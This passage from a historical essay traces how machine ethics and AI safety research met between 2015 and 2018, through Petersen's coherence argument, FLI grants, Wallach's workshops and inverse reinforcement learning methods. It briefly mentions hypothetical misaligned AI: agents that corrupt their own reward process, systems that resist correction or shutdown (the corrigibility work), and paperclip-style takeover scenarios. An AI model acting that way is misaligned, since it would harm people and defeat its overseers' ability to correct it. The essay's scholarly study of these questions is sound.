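Wallach's view of superintelligence hardly changed. In a talk from about 2018, he said he tried to play down the "more speculative possibilities", because there were many thresholds to cross first and people were losing sight of present problems. By then he was trying to organise an international congress on the governance of AI. In the preface to a new edition of *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2024) still refers to "speculative nightmares" of existential risk from superintelligent AI.

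### Petersen's argument from coherence

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) took Bostrom's scenario seriously and asked how a superintelligence would work out its goals. He argued from principles Bostrom already accepted that it was more likely to be ethical than Bostrom allowed. The chapter appeared in the Oxford University Press collection *Robot Ethics 2.0* (Niagara University, *Dr. Steve Petersen Offers Outlook on Coexistence of Humans & Robots*).

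Petersen begins with Bostrom's example of a machine that has to make as many paperclips as possible. Even this goal leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at the first use. It also leaves open whether something still counts as a paperclip if the machine has used up all the paper, and all the people, to make more of them. Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance but never all of them, so the machine would have to learn the rest of its goal.

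That leads to a puzzle, which Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. Suppose the machine changes its final goal from making paperclips of any kind to making useful ones. If it had a reason, it was judging the old goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it had no reason, it switched arbitrarily and learned nothing. Either way, it seems nothing can learn a final goal. Yet people seem to do so, as when Scrooge comes to value good company over money.

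Petersen's way out is to use coherence as the standard. A coherent set of beliefs and goals fits together without contradiction, and Petersen thinks this requirement is too formal to count as a goal itself. A machine might discover, for instance, that its goal both requires and forbids very small paperclips, and would have to revise the goal to remove the conflict. His full argument has seven steps:

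1. Designers cannot program every detail of a complex goal in advance.
2. A superintelligence with a complex goal therefore has to learn what the goal is.
3. The best way to learn a final goal is to look for coherence among possible goals and beliefs about the world.
4. Coherence includes consistency with the goals of one's future selves.
5. Software can copy and split itself, so no sharp line separates its future selves from its descendants, and it needs to be consistent with both.
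6. The same is true in the other direction, so the machine has to consider the goals of its predecessors, including the people who designed it.
7. The designers' goals are connected in the same way to everyone else's, and seeking coherence among everyone's goals plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

Petersen finds support for the first five steps in Bostrom's book and says he added the sixth himself. He defends the fourth with Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street developed from an example by Derek Parfit. Hortense cares about pain in the normal way, except that she never minds pain on a future Tuesday. She books an operation for next Tuesday and saves money on the anaesthetic. But when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and want to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know the plan. Petersen thinks she looks more like someone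 whose goals change twice a week than a rational person with an odd preference.

The sixth step makes the paperclip machine friendlier. It can see that its designers directed it towards their goals, just as it directs its successors towards its own. It can work out why people want paperclips, and so it aims to make paperclips that somebody can use, which requires people and paper to still exist. The seventh step is meant to cover a designer with evil intentions, since her goals are connected to other people's too. The result is close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, except that Petersen thinks a machine might arrive at it without being told to.

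### Objections to Petersen

The philosopher Allan Gibbard used the example of a consistent Caligula, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible, to show that a perfectly coherent agent can still be terrible. Petersen replies that his own argument depends both on coherence and on a fact that any superintelligence would know. This fact is that there are no sharp boundaries between one piece of software and another, or between the superintelligence's goals and those of others connected to it.

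But knowing this fact does not make anyone kind. Caligula could agree that no sharp line separates him from his victims and still want everyone to suffer. The sixth step has a similar weakness. A woman may know exactly why her parents wanted her to become a doctor and, without being incoherent, feel no obligation to become one. Bostrom (2003) had already distinguished moral understanding from motivation in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking but left the choice of its motives to its designers.

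Coherence also allows more than one answer. The machine can count only useful paperclips, or it can follow the literal instruction and treat the designers' purpose as a historical fact. Suppose it gives weight *p* to the purpose and *l* to the literal words, and chooses the reading with more weight. It will choose the friendly reading only if *p* is greater than *l*. Both readings can be made consistent with its other beliefs, so coherence does not determine the weights, and the designers still have to get them right.

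Petersen himself points to another gap in his argument, which covers only goals complex enough to need learning. Designers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, including its alloy, shape and range of sizes. If a machine with the goal of making such paperclips could become superintelligent, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He is inclined to think that so simple a goal could not support real intelligence, but he does not rely on this.

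He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. Even that requires a lot of confidence in each of the seven steps. If they were independent and equally likely, each would have to be about 84 per cent likely (0.84⁷ ≈ 0.30). The steps are not really independent, but the step from the designers' goals to the machine's own looks less likely than that.

Petersen thought a 30 per cent chance that the problem would solve itself was high enough to affect how much money should go to AI safety, since donors could spend the same money on saving people from starvation. But his estimate still left 70 per cent of the danger, and he agreed with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

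A more modest version of the idea avoids some of these objections. NYU's programme for an October 2016 conference on the ethics of AI lists Petersen's talk and one by Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan. Railton also connected concern for one's future self with concern for others, and he thought that empathy with both is crucial to how people learn to evaluate actions. But he did not expect a capable machine to develop this empathy automatically. He asked what capacities and experiences designers would have to provide, a question researchers can study in machines of limited ability.

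### Winfield's case against worrying

Winfield set out the sceptics' case in two Guardian articles a few months before the open letter. In *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, Winfield (2014) wrote that people were wrong to believe that ever cleverer machines would reach a singularity and overwhelm humanity. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, Winfield (2014) accused those who worry about a singularity of giving the hypothesis too much weight.

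To privilege a hypothesis is to single it out for attention before there is enough evidence to do so. Winfield's example was faster-than-light travel. If somebody asks you to consider the possibility that people will invent it within a hundred years, and then describes all the terrible ways they could misuse it, you might become frightened enough to want to stop all research on it and forget about climate change, even though the descriptions have not made the invention any more likely.

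He also thought the worry distracted people from risks that deserved their attention, such as climate change and bioterrorism.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's comparison with fire insurance only partly answers Winfield's objection. It requires only a small probability of disaster, but the same comparison could justify preparing for faster-than-light travel, and nobody can prepare for every imaginable disaster. Safety researchers also need evidence that superintelligence is more worth preparing for than other disasters.

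Winfield's analogy with faster-than-light travel is a poor one. Known physics gives strong reasons to think that nothing can travel faster than light, whereas the human brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and large companies were already paying people to try to build it. But none of this shows that machines can go far beyond human ability or will do so soon, so his demand for evidence remains reasonable.

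A published defence of Bostrom's book replied to a different sceptic, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had surveyed AI researchers and argued that the results refuted the surveys Bostrom had used to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, objects that Etzioni had not addressed the reason for the book's influence, which was its explanation of the problem. That is a fair reply to somebody who disputes the date, but it would not have satisfied Winfield, who thought people were already paying too much attention to descriptions of what might go wrong.

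Bostrom's critics disagreed with him for different reasons. Winfield doubted that superintelligence was a serious prospect. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that making a superintelligence behave ethically would be easier than Bostrom claimed. Petersen accepted that nobody could program ethical behaviour directly, but hoped that the machine would learn it.

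### The rest of the field

Allen had already said in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) that he was sceptical about the singularity. He objected that many who expected it assumed that intelligence is fundamentally computational. He also thought that machines able to follow moral principles, let alone understand them, were still a remote prospect. He seems to have made no public statement on long-term risk between 2015 and 2017.

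*Towards Moral Machines*, a later discussion with Michael and Susan Anderson, cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and his 2013 article on existential risk. These citations suggest that the subject had become hard to leave out by the 2020s, but they do not show whether the Andersons shared Bostrom's worries.

Peter Asaro and Ronald Arkin both worked on autonomous weapons and disagreed about them. In his abstract for the NYU conference, Asaro asked whether it is ethical to let a machine decide to kill without meaningful human control, and did not mention superintelligence. Arkin thought robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Wallach called him "a little naïve", because nobody knew how to make a robot tell a combatant from a civilian except in very tightly controlled conditions. The same argument could arise about a superintelligence, but neither side's case depended on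 one. Selmer Bringsjord and Matthias Scheutz studied how robots could follow norms, which did not require a view on superintelligence, so their research does not show what they thought about it.

Miles Brundage, who had argued in 2014 that machine ethics could not guarantee ethical behaviour, went further towards AI safety than most of these people. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), he reviewed Bostrom's book and, as the title suggests, thought the subject deserved serious attention. He later joined the Future of Humanity Institute. But he had come to machine ethics as a critic with an interest in policy, and had not built moral machines.

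Among people who had written on robot ethics, Petersen changed his subject most clearly. An earlier chapter of his had asked whether it would be ethical to create intelligent robots to serve people, and he now wrote about how a superintelligence would learn its goals. He built his argument from AI safety and moral philosophy, without using research on machine ethics. His reference list has at least nine works on AI safety, including three by Yudkowsky and papers on value learning and safely interrupting a learning system, but nothing by Moor, Wallach, Allen or the Andersons.

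## Grants, workshops and books that brought the two fields together, 2015–2018

After January 2015 some machine ethicists regularly met people who worried about superintelligence, though most machine ethicists did not change their minds about it. AAAI's annual conference opened in Austin, Texas, three weeks after the Puerto Rico meeting, and included a workshop on AI and ethics with papers from both fields. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson contributed a paper on deriving a machine's principles from cases on which ethicists agree. Bill Hibbard wrote about agents that might corrupt the process that generates their rewards. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong wrote about corrigibility. A corrigible system lets its programmers correct its goals or switch it off.

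These papers were from the same workshop but addressed different problems. The Andersons' reminder robot follows a rule and has no open-ended goal, so it has no incentive to resist its programmers. The Andersons therefore did not need a theory of corrigibility.

The workshop met again in Phoenix in February 2016. Jessica Taylor of MIRI had a paper on systems that choose at random among their better options instead of always taking the best one. Roman Yampolskiy classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous, and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, described a new project on moral decisions. By then all three had funding from the same programme.

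### The terms of FLI's grants

Elon Musk promised $10 million for research in January 2015. *$11M AI safety research program launched*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". FLI also used the term "AI safety" for the grants, though the open letter had not. The non-profit funder Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Almost 300 teams applied, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July 2015, according to Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015).

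The Future of Life Institute (FLI) call for proposals, reprinted in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, listed machine ethics under "law and ethics", alongside liability and autonomous weapons. The machine ethics entry repeated two of the priorities document's questions about self-driving cars. FLI expected to spend very roughly half the money on computer science, 20 per cent on policy, 15 per cent on education, and 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics combined.

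FLI gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Work on nearer-term problems qualified if the solutions were likely to be first steps towards long-term ones. An applicant proposing an ethical care robot therefore had a reason to explain how the work would help with much more capable machines. Conitzer's team hoped that its work would lead to "future highly-advanced AI systems acting ethically". Peter Asaro proposed to study who should be liable when a machine causes harm, and said this would help make future artificial agents "robust and beneficial".

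It is hard to tell from such sentences whether the money changed anyone's research. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme in April 2017, its staff had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue work the researchers would have done anyway.

### Where the money went

The table sorts the 37 projects by their published summaries and counts each once.

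| Subject | Projects | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, security and transparency of AI systems | 10 | Aiken, Dietterich, Ermon, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Platzer, Rubinstein, Veloso, Ziebart |
| Stability and control of advanced AI | 5 | Fallenstein, Herd, Kumar, Steunebrink, Weller |
| Value learning | 4 | Christiano, Evans, Russell, Sotala |
| Forecasting and research strategy | 4 | Baum, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Selman |
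| Law, policy and codes of conduct | 4 | Asaro, Bostrom, Roff, Wooldridge |
| Conferences and education | 4 | Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach |
| Machine ethics | 3 | Conitzer, Rossi, Weld |
| Economics and finance | 3 | Parkes, Webb, Wellman |

Two other projects could also be classed as machine ethics. Kaj Sotala wanted to find out whether deep learning could acquire "moral concepts" as people do, and Adrian Weller wanted to study AI agents that police other agents. Including both would bring machine ethics to five of the 37 projects.

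The programme's grants totalled $6.5 million. Nick Bostrom's centre for AI policy, shared between Oxford and Cambridge, received $1.5 million, or 23 per cent. The four conference and education grants came to $448,807, including $180,000 for Wendell Wallach. That left about $4.55 million for the other 32 projects, an average of $142,000, though individual grants varied a good deal. Conitzer's was $200,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*, while Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported $49,310 for a part-time researcher on forecasting.

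If the other projects received the average, the shares come out roughly as follows:

- Law, policy and codes of conduct received 30 per cent, most of it for Bostrom's centre.
- Value learning received 9 per cent.
- Machine ethics received 7 per cent, or 10 per cent with Wallach's workshops.

These estimates could be off by several percentage points, but even then machine ethics would not be a large part of the programme. Value learning did not get much more, and both got far less than work on making AI systems reliable.

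### The three machine ethics projects

Conitzer's team began from the observation that most AI systems evaluate a decision only by its consequences, whereas people also care about rights, promises, motives and roles such as being someone's parent. The team planned to identify such features through moral philosophy, surveys, and machine learning on people's moral judgements. It would then use game theory and voting theory to decide how much each should count.

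In Wallach and Allen's terms this is a hybrid approach. The Andersons had taken their duties from Ross, whereas Conitzer's team would derive some of the features from data. Data about moral judgements also contain prejudices. If most people in a survey favour their own relatives, the program will learn that kinship matters to them, but somebody still has to decide whether it ought to matter. The team hoped that people would notice their biases by comparing their own judgements with the system's. This works for a lapse that most other people do not make, but if everybody shares a bias, the system will have learned it too.

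Francesca Rossi planned to study groups of people and machines that make decisions together. She would write basic ethical "laws" as constraints, rank them, let the ranking vary with the context, and limit the risk of breaking them. Suppose a care robot may accept at most a 1 per cent chance of revealing a patient's diagnosis. One plan for getting help succeeds 95 per cent of the time but has a 3 per cent chance of revealing the diagnosis. A second plan succeeds 80 per cent of the time and has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it. The robot has to choose the second plan, however much more effective the first is. Rossi also wanted to find ways for machines to learn ethical principles.

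Daniel Weld's project came closest to AI safety, because it addressed a small-scale version of the problem that worried Bostrom. Weld pointed out that planning algorithms have no concept of harm and cannot distinguish good side effects from bad ones. He wanted a way to specify social norms that an agent "will not knowingly violate", though such an agent could still cause harm it cannot foresee.

In his value learning project, Stuart Russell proposed to extend inverse reinforcement learning into a cooperative game between a person and a machine, so that the machine would learn what the person wants and nobody would have to list the norms. Owain Evans of Oxford worked on a weakness of learning from behaviour, which is that people don't always do what they prefer. His algorithms would allow for the fact that people procrastinate, plan badly and act on impulse.

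At least three of the 37 lead researchers had published on machine or robot ethics before 2015. Wallach and Asaro were established in those fields, and Weld had co-written the 1994 article on the "first law of robotics". But Wallach received money for meetings and Asaro for research on legal liability. The largest sums for building moral machines went to computer scientists outside the community that had formed around the 2005 symposium. Heather Roff's project, on what "meaningful human control" of a weapon should mean, was not machine ethics by the Andersons' definition either.

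The programme therefore helped machine ethics as a subject more than it helped existing machine ethicists. It paid people with strong reputations in mainstream AI, whom the field had long lacked, to work on moral decisions. It also drew in the psychologist Joshua Greene, who taught a graduate seminar at Harvard in spring 2016 called "Evolving Morality: From Primordial Soup to Superintelligent Machines". The Future of Life Institute lists the seminar among the programme's results, along with a paper by Greene and others on embedding ethical principles in systems that help groups make decisions.

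### How the funders judged the results

In its review, Open Philanthropy judged the programme by how much it helped the field of AI safety grow. Its staff thought four projects were particularly likely to help, and another nine were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and these recipients would probably have pursued similar work anyway. The review names few projects, so it does not show what the staff thought of Conitzer's, Rossi's or Weld's.

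Daniel Dewey, a co-author of the priorities document, helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, where he contributed to the review. FLI's staff also read the review before publication, so it was not an outside evaluation. The reviewers were still open about what they did not know. They repeated FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant holders had organised or attended, but did not claim that the grants caused all of this activity.

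The Future of Life Institute funded similar work in a later round of grants, giving Peter Stone of the University of Texas $200,000 to study teamwork and "moral feedback" as a basis for safe robot behaviour, and Josh Tenenbaum of MIT $150,000 to study fair cooperation.

### Meetings with one side missing

Participant lists are a better guide than the number of workshops to how much the two fields mixed. In June 2016 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, and Rossi gave a talk on moral preferences. But the workshop on how to specify preferences, the one closest to machine ethics, had 19 participants, and none of them came from the circle of the Andersons, Moor and Wallach. Most worked at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, or were young machine learning researchers.

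Conitzer's team held a workshop on moral AI for about 20 students and staff. The team defended the bottom-up part of its approach, a guest presented a theory of moral reasoning as dialogue, and both sides decided that their views were complementary. The psychologist Molly Crockett and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong organised another meeting, which drew about 50 people. One panel there debated whether a machine could ever give reliable moral advice, a question in machine ethics rather than the control of superintelligence. Two of the speakers were sceptical of traditional top-down methods, and the other two thought newer alternatives were more promising.

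Other events mixed the two fields more. A workshop on ethics for AI at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in New York, on 9 July 2016, included papers on self-driving cars, superintelligence and the ethics of autonomous systems. Asaro took part, and Yampolskiy and a co-author contributed a paper on how somebody might deliberately create a malevolent AI. A month earlier, AI researchers and ethicists from several local centres had been invited to a one-day meeting at Oxford, along with people from the Future of Humanity Institute and its Cambridge counterpart.

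### Wallach's three workshops

Wallach designed his project to bring researchers from the two fields together. In a 2019 interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, he said he had applied for the grant because the AI researchers he met in Puerto Rico knew so little about machine ethics. He proposed three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in Garrison, New York. Russell, Bart Selman and Gary Marchant, Wallach's partner in the work on governance committees, agreed to chair them with him.

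Wallach's project covered more than two fields. In the 2016 AAAS abstract in which he complained about silos, he wrote that AI safety would need help from machine ethics, social robotics, resilience engineering, risk analysis, testing and law, among others. AI safety was now the common goal and machine ethics one of many contributors, whereas in 2008 he had counted Friendly AI as part of machine ethics.

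Twenty-five people attended the first workshop on 24–26 April 2016, including representatives of the engineers' association IEEE, the US Office of Naval Research, the World Economic Forum and AAAI. AAAI's president, Thomas Dietterich, spoke about testing and monitoring AI systems. The organisers wanted participants to learn about one another's research and form a loosely connected community. They left out law, autonomous weapons and unemployment, although Wallach had been speaking about all three. This kept the discussion closer to what machine ethicists and safety researchers might share.

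The second workshop, held from 30 October to 1 November 2016, had the theme "Value Alignment/Moral Machines", which combined a phrase from each field. The organisers invited mainly scientists, some of whom had never considered how to make artificial agents beneficial, and hoped these scientists would take it up as serious research. The workshop was therefore also meant to recruit researchers, and it could do so without bringing machine ethicists and safety researchers any closer together.

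The third workshop, in April 2018, was meant to find practical near-term problems whose solutions would lay foundations for controlling advanced AI. This was a sensible compromise between the fields, because machine ethicists could work on existing machines while safety researchers chose the problems that seemed likely to matter later.

Wallach described the plan for all three workshops in his slides for FLI's Asilomar conference. The title page is dated 5 January 2016, which must be a slip for 2017, because he reports in them who attended the April 2016 workshop and what it had excluded. The Future of Life Institute (2017) also dates its booklet of Asilomar participants to January 2017.

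One slide lists the tensions the workshops had to deal with. Participants used different terms and misunderstood one another, and the slide lists "the languages of ethics" as a separate item. Some cared about near-term problems and others about existential risk. Social theorists differed from physical scientists and engineers, people disagreed about how hard the problem was, and some preferred raising objections to looking for ways forward. Only one of these tensions is a dispute about the future of AI. The others would arise in almost any project that mixed philosophers with engineers, and a few days together can ease them.

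In 2019 Wallach called the workshops groundbreaking, but said they had shown that the computer scientists and AI researchers "knew very little about ethics issues", while the ethicists did not necessarily understand the challenges in AI in much depth.

The project had promised a special report, a journal issue and two public symposia. It held a public event in New York on 9 December 2016. According to The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, it planned to announce its policy recommendations on 4 December 2018, at the Carnegie Council in New York and at Yale. Rossi, Russell, Selman, Wallach and David Roscoe, all contributors to the final report, appeared on the Carnegie Council's 2018 panel of the same name.

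Wallach edited the report *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, which names seven other contributors: Carla Gomes, Marchant, Roscoe, Rossi, Russell, Selman and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The introduction has a part on "AI Safety and Ethics", and two of the essays are about trust in AI. The report is a real collaboration between Wallach, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, and Russell, the leading academic advocate of value alignment. But Wallach is the only one of the eight who had belonged to the machine ethics community of the 2000s, so the field's presence in the project depended heavily on him.

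The Hastings Center's *Policy Recommendations* quotes the executive summary's claim that the workshops "played a seminal role in catalyzing" a worldwide network of people and organisations devoted to AI safety and ethics. This is the organisers' own assessment and is probably too generous. The AAAI workshop in Austin took place before Wallach had his grant, and several other groups were already organising their own meetings by the time his first group met in Garrison.

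### New York University, October 2016

Two weeks before Wallach's second workshop, New York University held its conference on the ethics of AI. Its programme listed Russell, Yudkowsky, Wallach, Steve Petersen, Max Tegmark and FLI's Meia Chita-Tegmark in one three-hour session, "Artificial Intelligence and Human Values". This was the first session in this history to include both a founder of machine ethics, Wallach, and the founder of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky.

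The organisers still kept a separate session for "Building Morality into Machines" on the previous afternoon, with Rossi, the philosopher Peter Railton and the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram. The session addressed the traditional question of machine ethics, but none of its three speakers came from the field's founding group, and the programme did not include the Andersons, Moor or Colin Allen.

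Wallach called his talk "Moral Machines: From Machine Ethics to Value Alignment". He wrote in the abstract that as the subject moved from philosophy to engineering, there seemed to be "a concerted effort to discard the languages of ethics" and talk about value alignment instead. He compared this to the Enlightenment's replacement of "soul" with "self". He admitted that moral philosophy had failed in many ways and had never produced a clear procedure for making moral judgements that a programmer could use. But he wanted people to consider what they would lose before giving up its vocabulary.

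A simple case shows what he may have meant. A patient refuses a drug that his three relatives want him to take. Suppose a machine rates the strength of each person's preference, giving the patient 3 and each relative 2. If it adds up the preferences, the relatives win by 6 to 3. The language of ethics includes a competent patient's *right* to refuse, which settles the matter whatever the relatives want. An engineer could reply that people also prefer to live in a society that respects such rights, and that the machine should count this preference too. But the engineer would then have used the concept of a right to work out which preference was missing.

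Yudkowsky's abstract suggests why safety researchers felt they could do without this vocabulary. He argued that it would be hard to align an artificial general intelligence "even given an intuitively adequate choice of task". In his view, much of the difficulty would remain after people had agreed on what the machine should do. Settling the dispute between the patient and his relatives, for example, would not make a superintelligence carry out the decision as intended. Wallach was defending the tools for choosing a goal, while Yudkowsky was describing the difficulty of getting a powerful machine to pursue any goal safely, so they were addressing different problems and could both be right.

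### An anthology with two appendices

Wallach and Asaro also edited *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* (2017), an anthology of papers on both subjects, and reprinted the open letter and the priorities document as appendices. Readers interested in machine ethics would therefore also find an agenda that covers verification, security and the control of superintelligence, and that includes doubts about using machine ethics for very powerful systems. Both editors had received money from the programme that followed those documents, so their decision to reprint them is weak evidence of how other machine ethicists saw the documents.

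## Whether the research itself used common methods, 2015–2018

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers on value alignment and researchers on moral decision-making often modelled a machine that does not know what people value and has to find out, and some used the same mathematics. But the two groups' models usually learned from different kinds of data, and few of the researchers cited both fields. FLI helped to fund most of the projects, so different funders do not explain these differences.

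### From behaviour to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which the priorities document had recommended, works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. Let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. If a person behaves according to π, and π is the best behaviour for that person, then *R* has to satisfy

E[Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | π] ≥ E[Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | π′] for every other behaviour π′,

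where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero for everything always does, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

Researchers therefore add assumptions. A common one is that people choose better actions more often but not always:

P(*a* | *s*, θ) ∝ exp(α *Q*(*s*, *a*; θ))

Here θ stands for one possible reward function and *Q* for the total reward a person can expect after taking action *a*. If α is 0, the person chooses at random, and as α grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each θ based on the actions the machine has watched the person take.

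*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to have a robot watch people and adopt the rewards it infers. First, the robot would want for itself what the person wants, but a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should bring the coffee, not want to drink it. Second, IRL assumes that people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were learning from them, which is a poor way to teach, because somebody who makes coffee quickly never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

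The Berkeley team, which included Stuart Russell, proposed a game for two players, a human H and a robot R:

*M* = ⟨*S*, {*A*ᴴ, *A*ᴿ}, *T*, {Θ, *R*}, *P*₀, γ⟩

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world, and *T* gives the probability of each next state after both players act.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- Θ is the set of possible values of θ, which fixes the reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). Only the human knows θ.
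- *P*₀ gives the probability of each starting state and each θ, and both players know it.

The human and the robot receive the same reward, and that reward is higher if the robot learns θ, so nobody has to instruct the human to teach or the robot to learn.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human can make two items in total, and the robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. At the start, the robot has no information about θ except that it is between 0 and 1. The researchers prove that the robot should act on its average estimate of θ.

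Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she makes only what she prefers, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, acts on an average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. For any θ, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

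They tested the same idea on a simulated robot in a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A simulated human first steered the robot, either straight toward the highest reward or along a path designed to be informative. The informative path gave the robot a better estimate of the rewards on all three measures. The robot did best when it expected the human to be fairly good, but not perfect, at choosing actions.

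These results concern a single human who knows exactly what she wants, though the team thought it would be interesting to extend the game to groups with competing objectives. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later made larger games practical. Earlier methods had to plan what the human would do under every possible θ, so five actions and ten possible reward functions gave 5¹⁰ plans, nearly ten million. The new method removed this exponential growth and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

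### People who act against their own preferences

The formula for noisy choice treats every mistake as random, but people make some mistakes systematically. A smoker who wants to quit but still smokes every day would mislead an IRL program, just as the forgetful patient would. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models two sources of such mistakes, false beliefs and a bias towards the present.

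They represented the bias with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures how impatient the person is. The expected value of an action becomes

EU(*a*; *s*, *d*) = *U*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *kd*) + E[EU(*a*′; *s*′, *d* + 1)],

where *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action.

In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop is three steps away and worth 10 to her, and the café is five steps away and worth 24. If *k* is 1, each value is divided by one plus the number of steps. At the start the shop counts for 10/4 = 2.5 and the café for 24/6 = 4, so she heads for the café. At the shop door the shop counts for 10 and the café, now two steps away, for 24/3 = 8, so she goes in. They call her naive because she didn't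 foresee this. Beth has the same preferences but expects to give in at the shop, so she takes a seven-step route that avoids it. At the start, the café by that route counts for 24/8 = 3, which is still more than the shop's 2.5.

Given a record of someone's movements, the program works out which combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness would make those movements likely. In one test the person went to the doughnut shop twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, whereas a model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. That is too close to half to show that most people would reach the same conclusion as the program, but it suggests that people don't simply count visits.

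Muehlhauser and Helm had proposed modelling such inconsistencies in 2012, and Evans and colleagues built a working program based on a similar idea. They judged the program's results against other people's guesses about a person's preferences, and listed finding a better standard as a priority. The program can distinguish what a person values from what they do, but it doesn't assess whether those values are good.

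### Learning from moral judgements

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues wanted a general method for making moral decisions, to replace separate rules for each use. They proposed two routes and compared them with Wallach and Allen's top-down and bottom-up approaches, but reported no experiment.

One approach extends game theory. In the trust game, player 1 has $100 and may give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to player 2, who may return any part of it. If player 1 gives up $50, player 2 gets $150, and if he returns $75, she ends with $125. Assuming each player wants only money, standard game theory predicts that player 2 will return nothing and that player 1 will therefore give nothing. In practice, people in both roles generally give money.

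Conitzer and colleagues argue that simple altruism is an incomplete explanation, because player 2 owes something to player 1 for having trusted him. How much he should care about her depends on what she has already done. An earlier method of Conitzer's accounts for this by solving the game, changing the players' preferences based on the solution, and solving it again. After the change, player 2 wants player 1 to get back at least what she gave, so she can give up her $50 without expecting a loss.

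Some moral distinctions do not appear in a game. If a runaway train will kill one person unless player 1 diverts it towards another, both branches of the game end with one death. Many people think it matters that player 1 causes a death only by diverting the train, so the team proposed marking one action at each decision as the passive one.

The other route is machine learning. People judge a set of dilemmas, researchers describe each dilemma by morally relevant features such as harm, fairness and loyalty, and a program learns to predict the judgements. Like MedEthEx, the program learns from what people say is right, so the smoker, who can say that he ought to stop, is less of a problem for it than for IRL.

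Conitzer and colleagues hoped that combining many people's views would remove individual mistakes. If three people are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. But if a shared bias makes each of them right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right just 35 per cent of the time. Evans and colleagues had a method for modelling systematic mistakes, though they had applied it to choices, not moral judgements. Conitzer's team knew that the wording of a dilemma can systematically change people's answers, and could have tried to model that effect as Evans's group had modelled impatience, but they cite neither Evans nor any other work on IRL.

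Vincent Conitzer's team also had a different aim. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, he thought a rogue AI that wipes out humanity would not be a viable threat for a very long time, and his team concentrated on the hard moral choices people make every day.

### Measuring the distance from an ethical ordering

In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (2017), Loreggia, Rossi and Venable observed that a moral theory, like a person's preferences, ranks the available options. AI researchers already had ways to represent preferences, so the three asked which of these would suit which theory.

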